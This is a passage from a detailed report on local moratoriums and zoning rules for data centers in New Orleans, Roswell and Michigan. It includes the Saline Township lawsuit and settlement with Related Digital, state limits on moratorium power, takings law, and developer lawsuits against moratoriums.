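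In December 2026, council members Morrell and Jason Hughes proposed prohibiting data centers larger than 80,000 square feet (Mckendry, 2026, *New Orleans council proposes ban on large data centers*). Smaller ones could still be approved, but none would be allowed by right, and each project would go through at least four public meetings. The council had not adopted the proposal when Mckendry reported on it, and a committee hearing was scheduled for December 10. Morrell and Hughes had spoken strongly against data centers in January. Their proposal would use a definition to ban the largest ones, as Morrell said it would, but it would also create the path to approval that Adun feared.

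Leaving data centers undefined would not have protected residents for long. A later council could define and permit them in a single text amendment, with the same hearings and majority it would need if a definition already existed. The existing definition would save it only some drafting. In the meantime, the city would have had less protection against an applicant who called a data center an office. Residents who wanted a permanent ban therefore had good reason to support a definition and oppose the permissions attached to it.

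### Where a pause is necessary

A city like Sterling Heights, whose code already permits data centers in five districts, needs a moratorium if it wants new standards to cover the next project. If the code permits them by right, staff would have to approve any project that met the general standards, even if those standards dealt poorly with noise or electricity. The council could amend the code without a moratorium, but a developer might apply before it finished. The case for a moratorium was just as strong in Covington, Georgia, if the city treated data centers as a by-right use in industrial zones, as residents feared.

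The need for a moratorium is nearly as great where an official chooses the closest listed use. If the official decides even once that a data center is a warehouse, a code that does not mention data centers could end up permitting them. The official could reduce this risk by ruling in writing, before anyone applies, that no listed use fits. A developer could still challenge that ruling, and a later official might disagree with it, so a council that wants certainty while it drafts rules has good reason to impose a moratorium.

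Where a code prohibits unlisted uses, a moratorium is usually a precaution, but it matters more if the use table contains an entry that a data center could plausibly fit. Roswell's code already included "computer or data processing," so the city had a better reason for its moratorium than section 9.1.2.B alone would suggest. In New Orleans, given the Chief Zoning Official's reading, the immediate hold was mainly useful against projects presented as offices. Griffin more urgently needed rules that allowed data centers somewhere, and its moratorium helped mainly by giving staff time to write them.

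It is less clear whether the City of Saline's zoning ordinance prohibited data centers. Chris Atkin said the ordinance contained nothing on them, but its legal effect depends on how it treats unlisted uses and whether staff could have matched a data center to a listed one. Mayor Brian Marl's concern about annexation gave the city another reason to act.

The difference between the kinds of gap matters again if a moratorium ends without new rules. *Minneapolis Data Center Moratorium Ends After Veto Override Fails* (McBride, 2026) reports that this happened in Minneapolis in November 2026, after the council failed to override Mayor Jacob Frey's veto of new data center rules. It nearly happened in DeKalb County, Georgia, where commissioners rejected proposed definitions and standards on June 23, according to the county's *Data Center Text Amendment* (2026). The New Orleans planning staff noted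 that the county's moratorium had been due to expire that same day, but the county had extended it by 100 days. When a moratorium lapses under a code that prohibits unlisted uses, data centers remain prohibited unless a developer can establish a near match to a listed use or overturn the prohibition. Under a code like Sterling Heights's, developers can apply as soon as the moratorium ends, even though the city still has no standards for data centers.

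## What happened in Saline Township, which had no data center rules?

In September 2025, Saline Township, a farming community of 2,277 people beside the City of Saline, refused to rezone land for a data center. The developer sued two days later, the township settled within five weeks, and crews were starting the foundations by February 2026. Lawyers now use the case to warn other Michigan townships. The City of Saline, which adopted a moratorium in January 2026, was not a party to the lawsuit.

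### The request to rezone 575 acres

The developer was Related Digital, an offshoot of the real estate firm Related Companies. It compared four Michigan sites in the spring of 2025 and by May had a deal to buy land in the township from three local owners, according to Goldman's *A Michigan farm town voted down plans* (2026). The data center would occupy 250 acres of a 575-acre property. Related Digital described its tenant only as a large American public company. It turned out to be Oracle, which would run the site for OpenAI.

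Planet Detroit (2025) reported that transmission lines with enough spare capacity for the project already crossed the site, and that the developer called this probably the site's most important feature. The local utility, DTE, is to supply about 1,400 MW.

The land was zoned for agriculture, and the township's master plan, its long-term policy on land use, called for keeping the area rural. The zoning code had no rules for data centers. It did have an industrial and research district, I-1, which Anema says would have allowed a data center, but the zoning map assigned no land to it.

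In July 2025, Related Digital applied for a conditional rezoning, which limits the new zoning to one use and attaches conditions to it. The planning commission held a hearing and rejected the request. On September 10, the township board also rejected it, 4-1. Treasurer Jennifer Zink said that the project conflicted with the master plan and that the fire department and emergency services were not ready for it. She also argued that demand for data centers was regional, with "no specific demand" in the township. Clerk Kelly Marion, the only member to vote yes, told Goldman that she did not favor the data center but doubted the township could win in court.

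Related Digital and the landowners sued in Washtenaw County Circuit Court on September 12. The Sun Times News published excerpts from the complaint. The three counts alleged exclusionary zoning, that the refusal and the existing agricultural zoning were arbitrary, and that the township had violated the owners' right to due process.

### What a developer must show in Michigan

Section 207 of the *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006), MCL 125.3207, forbids a zoning ordinance or decision that totally prohibits a land use in a community when there is a "demonstrated need" for it there or in the surrounding area. A community may still exclude a use that is unlawful or for which it has no appropriate location.

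A developer must first show that the community excludes the use altogether. This may be possible even if a district allows the use on paper. In 1989, the owners of 49 acres in Augusta Township, also in Washtenaw County, asked to build a mobile-home park. The township had zoned 96 acres for mobile homes, but that land was next to a toxic-waste landfill, had no water or sewer service, and belonged mostly to the township supervisor, who planned to keep farming it. In *English v Augusta Township*, Shepherd (1994) wrote for the Court of Appeals that the district was a "subterfuge" for keeping mobile homes out.

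The developer must then show need. In the Augusta Township case, the court accepted testimony that numerous developers had asked about building mobile-home parks and that the township had turned them away. In other decisions, courts have required more than a developer's wish to build. In *Earl Anspaugh v Imlay Township* (2010), the Michigan Court of Appeals repeated a rule from an earlier billboard case that the need must be a public need of the community's residents and not just the plaintiff's "private economic self-interest."

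Finally, the proposed use must suit the location. The Augusta Township owners met this requirement because a water line ran near their land, the sewers could be expanded and the roads were adequate. The township planned to keep part of the property agricultural, but the court saw no good reason to treat that part differently from the rest.

Even if a developer proves all of this, the court does not rezone the land. The judges in the Augusta Township case canceled a lower court's order to rezone because zoning is a legislative power. They instead told the lower court to forbid the township from interfering with the mobile-home park, which still had to go through site-plan review.

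Related Digital had a strong case on the first point. Saline Township had no industrial land on its zoning map or its master plan's future land use map, so it could not point to even a poor site.

The township had more to argue about need. It could have argued that a data center for a national AI company met no public need of the people in the surrounding area. The developer could have answered that the state encouraged data centers through its tax law and that other companies were proposing them nearby. Zink's point that demand was regional would have helped the township little, because the statute counts need in the surrounding area. David Landry, the lawyer who would have defended the township, told residents that this area could include all of Washtenaw County.

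The transmission lines favored the developer on the question of location. The township's best counterargument was probably its lack of fire and emergency services, since Landry said exclusionary zoning is hard to disprove "unless there's a severe impact on your infrastructure" (Planet Detroit, 2025). But the developer might have offered to pay for those services, as it later did.

### Why the township settled

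No court weighed these arguments. The board voted 4-1 on October 1 to settle, with Supervisor Jim Marion opposed, and the consent judgment took effect as a court order on October 15. WEMU's *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Landry, the lawyer who recommended the settlement, said of the township's lack of industrial land, "That's exclusionary zoning." No judge has ruled on that claim.

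Money was a major factor in the decision. The township's annual budget was about $1 million, and its insurance covered zoning lawsuits only up to $500,000, including legal fees, township attorney Fred Lucas told The Sun Times News. He had warned residents that the developer might add a claim for damages, and told them that a northern Michigan township had recently been ordered to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute. Such an outcome is "rare," Lucas said, "but it's not impossible."

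The board also doubted that a victory would keep the land in farming. The owners had withdrawn it from a state farmland preservation program and said they might otherwise sell it for solar power or housing. Lucas also raised the possibility that the developer would work with a public university, which does not have to follow local zoning. The township would then have had a data center but no tax revenue and no control over the site. The settlement addresses this by barring the developer from selling or leasing the property to tax-exempt organizations.

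The main terms below come from Sheldon's *Saline Township Settles Lawsuit As Data Center Project Moves Forward* and The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Noise | At most 55 decibels at every property line |
| Cooling | No evaporative cooling that uses large amounts of water |
| Other water use | Restrooms, landscaping, humidity control, fire protection and maintenance only |
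| Neighbors' wells | Monitoring wells around the site, and repairs at the developer's expense if the data center dries up a well |
| Land | About 200 acres kept as farmland, wetlands and open space, including 47.5 acres of wetlands under a conservation easement |
| Permitted uses | A data center with its accessory uses, and farming; no expansion, solar farm or power plant |
| Setback | At least 75 feet from property lines and Michigan Avenue |
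| Closure | A fund of $5 million to $10 million for removing the data center and restoring the land |

The developer also agreed to pay $14 million: $8 million for area fire departments, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for community projects. The board had negotiated the fire money up from $5 million and the farmland money up from $2 million.

The water terms appear to be strict. Anema puts the data center's reported use at 10,000 to 20,000 gallons a day, a small fraction of what some large sites evaporate. According to Planet Detroit (2025), resident Tim Bruneau objected that avoiding evaporative cooling would increase the data center's electricity use. The promise to repair wells is weaker than it looks because, according to The Sun Times News, neighbors must prove that the data center caused the damage. The monitoring wells may help them prove it.

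### An industrial site on agricultural land

Crews began moving earth in November 2025. On December 18, state energy regulators conditionally approved DTE's contracts to power the site without first holding a contested case, which is a deeper review, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan regulators approve Saline Twp data center request with conditions* (2025).

The township board rezoned the land from agricultural to industrial only afterward, on January 14, 2026. It did so "as ordered by the Washtenaw County Circuit Court," according to wording quoted in ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026). On January 28, the board voted 5-0 to change the zoning back.

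Landry had advised the reversal, saying that another industrial company could replace the data center if it closed while the land was still zoned industrial. Sheldon explains in *Saline Twp Rescinds Industrial Zoning, Ends Data Center Referendum Path* that the data center did not need the new zoning because the consent judgment permits it. The vote also ended residents' attempt to force a referendum, because Michigan voters can challenge a rezoning at the ballot box but not a consent judgment.

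Kathryn Haushalter, who lives across the road, tried to reopen the settlement. Her lawyer, Robby Dube, argued that the judgment amounted to a conditional rezoning, which the township's ordinance prohibited. Lucas had told Planet Detroit (2025) that case law allows consent judgments to be used this way. On February 20, Judge Julia Owdziej refused to let Haushalter join the case. She found that the request came too late, and video showed that the board had voted on the settlement in public, even though the minutes suggested otherwise. That ruling, too, left open whether the original refusal was lawful.

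By then, the project was hard to stop. According to Planet Detroit, the developers' lawyer told the court that they had paid DTE a nonrefundable $40 million deposit and ordered $2 billion in equipment. Saline Township warned drivers to expect concrete trucks for the foundations starting the week of February 9. Company leaders held a groundbreaking ceremony in June.

### The tax decision of July 2026

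The consent judgment also required the township to approve a 50 percent property tax break for 12 years. The project's value was $4.8 billion when the parties settled, but by July 2026 Oracle put it at $43 billion. At that value, the tax break would be worth about $147 million a year, more than ten times the developer's one-time payments under the settlement. Most of the lost revenue would otherwise go to education and Washtenaw County, Bridge Michigan reported.

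On July 14, the board approved the tax break only for the first $4.8 billion, which cut its value to less than $20 million a year. The township's attorney then warned that the cap violated the consent judgment and could expose the township to damages, according to Planet Detroit (2026). On July 17, the board voted 5-0 to remove the cap but kept a clause that lets the township recover the money if the project does not meet its conditions.

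In August, Haushalter and attorney Ellis Boal asked the State Tax Commission to deny the tax break. The tax break depends on an industrial development district, and Boal argued that the township had never held a hearing required to create one. *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (Michigan Advance, 2026) reported that the board had scheduled the hearing for September 10, 2025, but dropped it after refusing the rezoning.

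### Would an ordinance have changed the result?

Anema presented the case as a "cautionary tale" at the 2026 conference of the Michigan Townships Association. He told township officials that "rural character" and the master plan "will not save you." He advised them to adopt a data center ordinance before an application arrives, and to consider a temporary moratorium while they write it. He said the ordinance should allow data centers somewhere but not everywhere.

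The advice is sound, but it works only if the ordinance also provides suitable land. A data center definition and a noise limit would not have answered Related Digital's first count if the zoning map still had no industrial district. Lucas and Landry both blamed the lack of industrial land, and Lucas thought other communities might be better able to resist.

The Imlay Township case suggests how much a township can help its legal defense by zoning land for a disputed use. A company sued the township in 2001, when it had no land zoned for heavy industry. The township zoned some in 2004, while the suit was pending, and won. The Court of Appeals held that the new district did not have to be the most convenient for the company's asphalt trucks, as long as it was reasonably suitable. The opinion is unpublished, so other courts do not have to follow it, and the township litigated for more than eight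 years to get it.

Saline Township could perhaps have used the same defense if it had zoned suitable land elsewhere. The developer claimed that few if any other sites in the township had the necessary size, roads and power. If that was true, an ordinance that set aside truly suitable land might have had to allow data centers on or near the same farmland. The developer could also have continued with its other two counts, which did not depend on the township excluding data centers entirely. So an ordinance would have given the township a better chance of deciding where a data center went and under what limits, but probably not of keeping one out.

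A moratorium would have helped only if the township had adopted it in time. Lucas said the proposal "just suddenly came to the township," and by July 2025 the application was already in. A developer can also sue over a moratorium. In August 2026, the developers of a proposed 100 MW data center sued Gibraltar, Michigan, in federal court over its moratorium. In *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium* (Allnutt, 2026), a legal expert said that moratoriums typically hold up and that the suit might be a way to get the city to negotiate.

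Some people in the township draw other lessons. Bruneau thought the township should have demanded far more money or refused to settle. Another resident, E. Frederick Gall, started a recall effort against three board members because he thought they had not fought hard enough. Barry Lonik, a land preservation consultant, told Goldman that the township already updated its master plan and zoning regularly, but that this had not stopped the data center. He recommends conservation easements, in which owners permanently restrict development on their own land. Easements would make it harder to assemble a large site, but they need willing owners, and the three who sold to Related Digital wanted to sell.

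The township may face another claim of exclusionary zoning. In October 2025, Lucas said that having an industrial site could protect the township from further claims, but the January vote removed that site from the industrial district. A second data center developer would have trouble claiming that the township bans data centers, since one is under construction, but a factory developer could still argue that the zoning map has no industrial land. At the January meeting, the board discussed a moratorium on industrial development and asked the planning commission to study where future industry could go.

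## What gives a local government the power to impose a moratorium, and what limits it?

A local government's power to impose a moratorium can come from state statutes, the state constitution or a home rule charter, which works as a local constitution. A zoning gap provides only a reason to use that power. In Arkansas, the City of Little Rock's draft for an 18-month pause, the *Temporary Hyperscale Data Center Moratorium & Public Review Ordinance*, covers the power and the reasons in separate sections. The authority section cites the state's planning statute and home rule law. One of the findings that follow is that the zoning chapter lacks adequate standards for hyperscale data centers.

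### Michigan, Georgia and New Orleans

Michigan's Zoning Enabling Act has no section on moratoriums. Local officials treat a short pause as part of the power to zone and rely on the courts to agree. Fruitland Township's *Data Center Moratirum Ordinance* cites the act in general terms and states, without naming a case, that Michigan courts have recognized moratoriums as "a common and legitimate tool to preserve the status quo." Sylvan Township's ordinance contains a similar finding. The wording resembles a passage in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court's main decision on moratoriums. But that case concerned compensation for landowners, and the Court did not decide what Michigan law allows a township to do.

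Michigan lawyers expect courts to ask whether the length of a moratorium is reasonable. Christopher Patterson, who advises municipalities, said this depends on how much time and research the new rules need, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking*. He called six months to a year a "pretty tight timeline" for writing rules but said courts have generally accepted moratoriums of that length. The City of Saline's one-year moratorium is at the top of that range. Fruitland Township's lasts six months, but the board can extend it by resolution and the ordinance sets no maximum, so repeated extensions could take it past a year.

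Georgia's constitution gives cities and counties the power to zone, and a home rule statute lets cities legislate on local matters. The City of Savannah's draft moratorium cites both. The state's Zoning Procedures Law requires notice and a public hearing before a local government makes a "zoning decision." In *City of Roswell v. Outdoor Systems, Inc* (Fletcher, 2001), the Georgia Supreme Court considered whether a moratorium is such a decision and ruled for Roswell.

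That dispute also began with a gap in the rules. In November 1999, a trial court struck down Roswell's sign ordinance as unconstitutional. The council responded with a resolution barring the city from accepting applications for signs larger than 128 square feet or taller than 12 feet. The resolution was to expire by January 1, 2000, which gave the council about a month to write new rules. Outdoor Systems, a billboard company, applied for four signs during that month and sued when the city did not approve them. The trial court sided with the company because the council had not given the notice that the Zoning Procedures Law requires.

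The Georgia Supreme Court reversed that ruling in July 2001. The statute defines a zoning decision as a "final legislative action," and Chief Justice Fletcher wrote that a one-month pause was not final. He also relied on the pause's limited scope and on the court order that had prompted it. In his view, a hearing on the pause would have given residents little to comment on. The council did hold a hearing on the new sign rules.

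Two justices disagreed with that reasoning. Justice Benham thought the moratorium was valid because the statute covers rules that divide land into zones or districts, and this rule applied to the whole city. He accused the majority of inventing an exemption for reasonable interim measures. Justice Carley dissented, arguing that the moratorium was final for an owner who lost the right to put up a sign, so the city should have held a hearing first.

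The decision helps Georgia cities, but it doesn't settle how long they can pause data centers without a hearing. Roswell's 2026 moratorium started at 90 days, and a 95-day extension made it about six times as long as the billboard pause. It covered new data centers of every size, and no court had struck down the city's existing code. A developer could cite each difference to argue that the 2001 exemption does not apply. The city could answer that its moratorium was still temporary, covered a single use and gave staff time to write rules. Benham's reasoning would protect a citywide moratorium of any length, but no other justice joined him.

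Savannah's drafters avoided the question. Their draft of a 155-day moratorium cites the Roswell decision, but its recitals also state that the city gave notice and held a public hearing under the Zoning Procedures Law. If the city did give notice and hold the hearing, it would not need the exemption.

Of the three cities, New Orleans has the most detailed written power to impose a moratorium. Section 3-126 of its home rule charter authorizes the city council to impose temporary prohibitions when they are necessary for public health, safety or welfare. *Article 19 Temporary Prohibitions* of the city's zoning ordinance sets the procedure and time limits. An interim zoning district lasts one year. The council can extend it by 180 days, and then by up to 180 more if the city has not completed the required review. *Louisiana Moratoria* lists only the first extension. With both extensions, a district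 can last just under two years, as one on commercial short-term rentals did from November 7, 2023 until it expired on November 5, 2025.

Article 19 also requires the city to wait at least a year after an interim district expires before imposing a prohibition with substantially the same effect on the same area.

The immediate hold of January 2026 is based on the same article. As soon as the council adopts a motion to consider an interim district, city agencies must refuse new applications that conflict with it. They can still process complete applications that arrived earlier.

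Each interim district has its own appeals process. In a 2023 district on residential short-term rentals, planning staff had 60 days to review an appeal, considering neighboring uses, traffic and environmental effects. The council then had 60 days to decide. Appeals in some other districts go directly to the council. In an interim district for hotels and other lodging, adopted in May 2026, an appeal costs $1,500 and counts as denied if the council does not act in time. The appeals process that worried opponents of data centers in New Orleans can therefore lead to an exemption, but usually only if the same council that voted for the moratorium approves it.

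### States with stricter rules

Texas lets cities impose moratoriums but requires a slow adoption process and limits how long they last. According to the City of San Antonio's *City Council Discusses Moratorium on Data Center Construction* (2026), the process takes about three months, and the moratorium can then last 90 days, with extensions up to 180 days. The delay works against the usual purpose of a pause, because developers who hear about the proposal can file applications before it takes effect. San Antonio's council was still discussing a moratorium in August 2026, but city staff had already drafted data center amendments to the development code, which may be the quicker way to fill a zoning gap.

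Texas counties have much less power. Hill County, south of Fort Worth, adopted a one-year moratorium in 2026, and a developer, RCM Hill, sued in federal court on May 27. Lakelander (2026) reported that the company had spent more than 16 months and $1 million obtaining about 800 acres for a data center. RCM Hill argued that the county had exceeded its authority and could owe more than $100 million.

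Hill County repealed the moratorium in early June and adopted a new approval process instead. Texas cities can zone, but counties typically cannot block development, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The law firm K&L Gates wrote in *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) that the repeal "appears to validate" the developer's argument. The repeal is only indirect evidence for that argument, since no court had ruled and the county may have wanted to avoid the cost of a lawsuit. The issue matters beyond Hill County because developers plan to build almost half of the state's proposed data centers on unincorporated land, outside any city's zoning.

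Section 160D-107 of North Carolina's General Statutes governs moratoriums by cities and counties. It requires a local government to explain in writing what problem makes the pause necessary and which alternatives it considered. The ordinance must also list the approvals it suspends, set an end date, justify the length, and include a schedule for the work to be done. A missing definition could be the stated problem, but the local government would still have to explain why it could not simply amend the code.

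Thomae (2026) reports in *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments* that dozens of North Carolina local governments adopted data center moratoriums in the first half of 2026. Charlotte, the state's largest city, unanimously approved a 150-day moratorium in June. Forsyth County's commissioners, however, rejected a proposed moratorium around the end of September after their attorney raised concerns about legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*).

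If a state's planning statute does not mention moratoriums, a court may rule that local governments cannot impose them. Hellam Township, Pennsylvania, had suspended some residential development for a year while it revised its plans and ordinances. In *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the township lacked the power to do this. The state's planning code lets municipalities regulate development, but the court considered the power to suspend it a separate one that the legislature had not granted. Michigan's statute does not mention moratoriums either, but officials there have concluded that local governments can impose them.

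Pennsylvania municipalities have another way to deal with a zoning gap. State law lets a municipality declare its own zoning ordinance invalid and take 180 days to correct it, during which it does not have to consider landowners' challenges to the defect. A township whose code doesn't provide for data centers anywhere could use this procedure, but it would have to admit that the code is defective.

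### When does a moratorium take property?

Even a city with clear authority under state law must comply with the US Constitution. The Fifth Amendment requires governments to pay for private property they take for public use, and a regulation can count as a taking if it restricts property severely enough. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule that permanently removes all economic value from land is usually a taking, whatever the government's reasons.

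Landowners at Lake Tahoe asked the Court to apply that rule to a temporary ban. From August 1981 to April 1984, a regional agency stopped almost all building on environmentally sensitive land while it prepared a plan to protect the lake from runoff. The owners argued that they had lost every use of their land for those 32 months and that the agency therefore automatically owed them compensation.

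The Court rejected the argument by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that judges must consider the property as a whole, including its use after the moratorium, since the land recovers its value when the restriction ends. He added that automatic compensation would make ordinary permit delays expensive and encourage officials to rush their planning. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, saw little practical difference between a long temporary ban and a permanent one. He counted nearly six years of lost use, because a court injunction had stopped building after the moratorium ended.

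*Tahoe-Sierra* held only that a 32-month moratorium is not automatically a taking. A moratorium of that length could still be unlawful, and the Court suggested that one lasting more than a year may deserve special skepticism. To decide whether a moratorium is a taking, judges must weigh three factors from an earlier case, *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): how much the rule costs the owner, how far it interferes with the reasonable expectations behind the investment, and what kind of government action it is. The length of a moratorium affects all three.

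A 90-day data center moratorium like Roswell's original one would very probably survive this test. A developer might face a similar delay in an ordinary permit review. The owner can still use the land for any other purpose the zoning allows, whereas the Tahoe owners could build almost nothing.

The one-year moratoriums in Saline and New Orleans would also have a good chance of being upheld, especially if officials used the year to write rules. Developers would have their strongest claim where they had already made large commitments that the law encouraged. In Hill County, RCM Hill said the pause threatened its ability to meet state requirements for requesting a grid connection. A one-year moratorium could then delay the company by more than a year. But a court would normally look at what the land is still worth, and 800 acres may still be valuable even if they cannot hold a data center for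 a year.

Lochbuie, Colorado, has adopted a five-year moratorium on AI data centers. In *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too* (Jeffrey, 2026), the town's mayor writes that residents worried about the water supply and that one large data center can use as much water as the whole town. Five years is nearly twice as long as the Tahoe moratorium and is hard to justify as the time needed to write a zoning chapter. A court might see it as a decision to exclude data centers for the foreseeable future, which would weaken the town's position on the character of its action.

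A landowner in Lochbuie could nevertheless lose a takings claim if the land remained valuable for houses, shops or farming. A challenge under state law may be a greater risk to the town, because it would raise the simpler question of whether the town needed five years. Jeffrey advises that other towns can do the same, but that also depends on the state, and a Texas city could not.

If a court finds that a moratorium was a taking, the government must pay for the period when the moratorium was in force, even after repealing it, under the Supreme Court's holding in *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987). A quick repeal, like Hill County's, limits that period.

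### How procedure can invalidate a moratorium

The City of Saline took a legal risk by imposing its moratorium through a resolution. A developer could argue that the zoning ordinance requires the city to process applications, and that the council can suspend that requirement only by passing another ordinance, with the usual notice and hearing. Fruitland Township reduced this risk by adding its moratorium to the zoning ordinance as a separate article. A resolution was enough for Roswell's billboard moratorium, and in New Orleans a motion can stop applications because Article 19 expressly gives it that effect.

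Councils sometimes declare an emergency to act without the normal delay. Roswell called its January 2026 measure an emergency moratorium, and Little Rock's draft would also declare an emergency. In states that legally require an emergency finding, a council needs evidence to support it. California lets cities and counties adopt an urgent zoning pause by a four-fifths vote, initially for 45 days, but only if they find a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare.

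Imperial County, in southeastern California, lost a case on that requirement. Its supervisors voted unanimously in June 2026 to freeze all data center projects through July (Suzuki, 2026, *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium*). A developer that had proposed a very large data center in the county challenged the freeze in *Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, LLC v. County of Imperial*. The company said its project would bring about 2,500 construction jobs and 100 permanent ones (Trellis, *California Judge Skeptical of County's Data Center Freeze*).

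In September, the court struck down Imperial County's freeze because the county had not provided enough evidence of a current and immediate threat (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). The county had wanted time to study the effects of large data centers, which is a common reason for a moratorium but does not prove that harm is about to occur. A county relying on a zoning gap would also have to show what damage an unregulated data center was likely to cause, and how soon. The ruling did not approve the project, which still needs an environmental review, and the county said it was preparing a new moratorium to address the court's concerns.

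Exemptions can protect a moratorium from challenges by the owners it affects most. Little Rock's draft exempts projects with vested rights but defines those rights narrowly. A developer would need to have a final city permit or approval and to have spent substantially in reliance on it. Land purchases, option payments and feasibility studies generally would not count, so RCM Hill's spending on land would have done little to establish vested rights under the draft.

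Savannah's draft allows hardship exceptions, but few developers could qualify. An applicant would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the moratorium leaves the property with no economically viable use. The owner of a 200,000-square-foot warehouse would have difficulty proving this because the building can still be used as a warehouse. The applicant would also need binding, financially secured commitments to offset the data center's effects on water, electricity and roads. The drafters included written criteria partly because of *Davidson Mineral Properties v. Monroe County* (1987), a Georgia case they cited as a warning against giving officials uncontrolled discretion.

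Applications already on file need separate treatment. Savannah's draft would preserve their filing dates but put them on hold so that the city could finish its rules before deciding on them. New Orleans gives developers more certainty by allowing its agencies to continue processing complete applications.

The rules for extending a moratorium also differ, as this comparison shows.

| Place | Initial length | Possible extension | Condition |
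|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | One year | 180 days, then up to 180 more | The second requires an unfinished review and no report to the council |
| Savannah (draft) | 155 days | One, of up to 60 days | A finding that the study is incomplete and the pause is still necessary |
| Fruitland Township | Six months | No stated limit | A board resolution allowing more time for review |
| Little Rock (draft) | 18 months | None stated | Public hearings every six months; the board can end the pause early |

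New Orleans and Savannah allow more time when the work is unfinished, which could reward a city for being slow. North Carolina law is stricter and lets a local government extend a moratorium only if it has taken all the reasonable steps it promised and new facts justify the delay. California requires a written report on what a city or county has done about the problem, at least ten days before an urgent pause or an extension expires. Little Rock's draft provides for no extension, but its hearings every six months would produce similar evidence. Such a record could help any city if a court reviews whether its moratorium is reasonable, because it would show what staff did with the time.

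### Developers with projects under way

Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* reports that several developers claim in federal lawsuits that local governments denied them due process by adopting moratoriums to target them. These suits tend to arise where a moratorium followed soon after a proposal. The timing allows a developer to argue that the council wanted to stop one project and wrote general reasons afterward, but it doesn't prove bad faith, since a proposal often leads officials to discover a gap in their zoning rules.

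Commissioners in Chatham County, North Carolina, adopted a 12-month moratorium on February 11, 2026. The county's *Data Center Moratorium* explains that staff needed time to study best practices, effects and standards. Eco TIP West had already spent $11 million on a 750 MW project on land zoned for heavy industry, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). The company sued in state court.

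In its complaint, Eco TIP (2026) argued that the moratorium was invalid and violated the state's limits on down-zoning, which reduces what owners may do with their land. It argued that even if the moratorium was valid, its project was exempt or had a vested right to continue. It also claimed "permit choice," a North Carolina rule that applies when regulations change between an application and the decision on it, and lets the applicant choose the version in force when it applied. It sought damages for alleged violations of its constitutional rights.

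A state judge sided with the developer in September. Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban* describes the outcome as an exemption, but its summary also says that the judge rejected the moratorium, and doesn't give the grounds for the ruling. An exemption would let the county keep enforcing the moratorium against other developers, while a ruling that the moratorium was invalid would not.

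North Carolina courts had already limited the use of moratoriums against pending applications. *2007 North Carolina Land Use Litigation* (Owens, 2008) lists *Robins v. Town of Hillsborough* under vested rights and moratoriums. In that case, a town paused and then banned asphalt plants while an application was pending, and the state Supreme Court held that the applicant was entitled to a decision under the rules in force when he applied. An incomplete application may not give the same protection. One issue in *Ashe County v. Ashe Cnty. Plan. Bd.* (North Carolina Judicial Branch) was whether a developer could claim permit choice despite a dispute over completeness and a moratorium that had since expired.

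Nashville's government has done better in court so far. On July 21, 2026, its council unanimously paused all data center permits until December 1 and passed strict permanent regulations at the same meeting, Nashville Scene reported. DC BLOX, which planned a data center next to the Nashville Zoo, sued on August 11 and called the moratorium a "targeted attack." The company claimed that the moratorium violated its right to equal protection. It also pointed out that the zoning administrator had found a data center an acceptable use under the zoning in force when the company applied for permits earlier in the year, according to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026).

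DC BLOX did not need to argue that the code allowed a use it didn't mention, because the official responsible for interpreting the code had already found that it did. But an opinion that a use is allowed is weaker than a permit, and a developer who claims a denial of due process must identify a legally protected property interest.

The federal court largely dismissed the suit in October, according to Akers's *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, apparently about the same decision, reports that the judge found the developer inconsistent about what kind of property interest it was claiming. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the developer can try again with a better complaint. It did not establish that Nashville's moratorium was lawful in every respect.

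Another case involving Nashville may help developers get a hearing sooner, though it had nothing to do with data centers. The city had refused to process an application from a company called SW Nashville EB Owner, and a district court dismissed the company's takings and due process claims as premature. On August 14, 2026, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee, Michigan, Kentucky and Ohio, reversed that decision and held that the claims were ready for a court to consider, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). A city in those states will find it harder to argue that a developer must wait for a final permit decision when the city is refusing to process the application, but the developer still has to prove its claims.

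The ruling could matter in the federal suit over the moratorium in Gibraltar, Michigan. The developer, Raeden, applied in February to build on a former steel site, and the city adopted its moratorium on March 9. The company says the existing zoning permitted the project and the city's timing shows it meant to defeat the pending application, according to Oladimeji (2026), in *Raeden Says Michigan Moratorium Unlawfully Halted Gibraltar Data Center Project*. In Cave City, Kentucky, an industrial developer filed two lawsuits after the city imposed a one-year moratorium within days of receiving plans for a 600-acre, 1,200 MW campus, Napoli Shkolnik's *Data Center Bans & Moratoriums* reports.

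## How did the three cities use the pause, and where did it end?

In early December 2026, the New Orleans City Council was still considering permanent rules for data centers. Roswell's staff had drafted an ordinance by June, but it is unclear whether the city council adopted it. The City of Saline had about a month left on its one-year moratorium. It is unclear whether its staff had produced the plan for new rules that the council requested in January.

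### Roswell

Roswell's planning commission began early in the year by approving a new definition of "Computer or Data Processing Facilities," the use already listed in the code that a data center developer was most likely to invoke. By June, a broader proposal would establish data centers as a separate use, according to *Planning Commission Special Called Meeting*, a summary of the commission's minutes.

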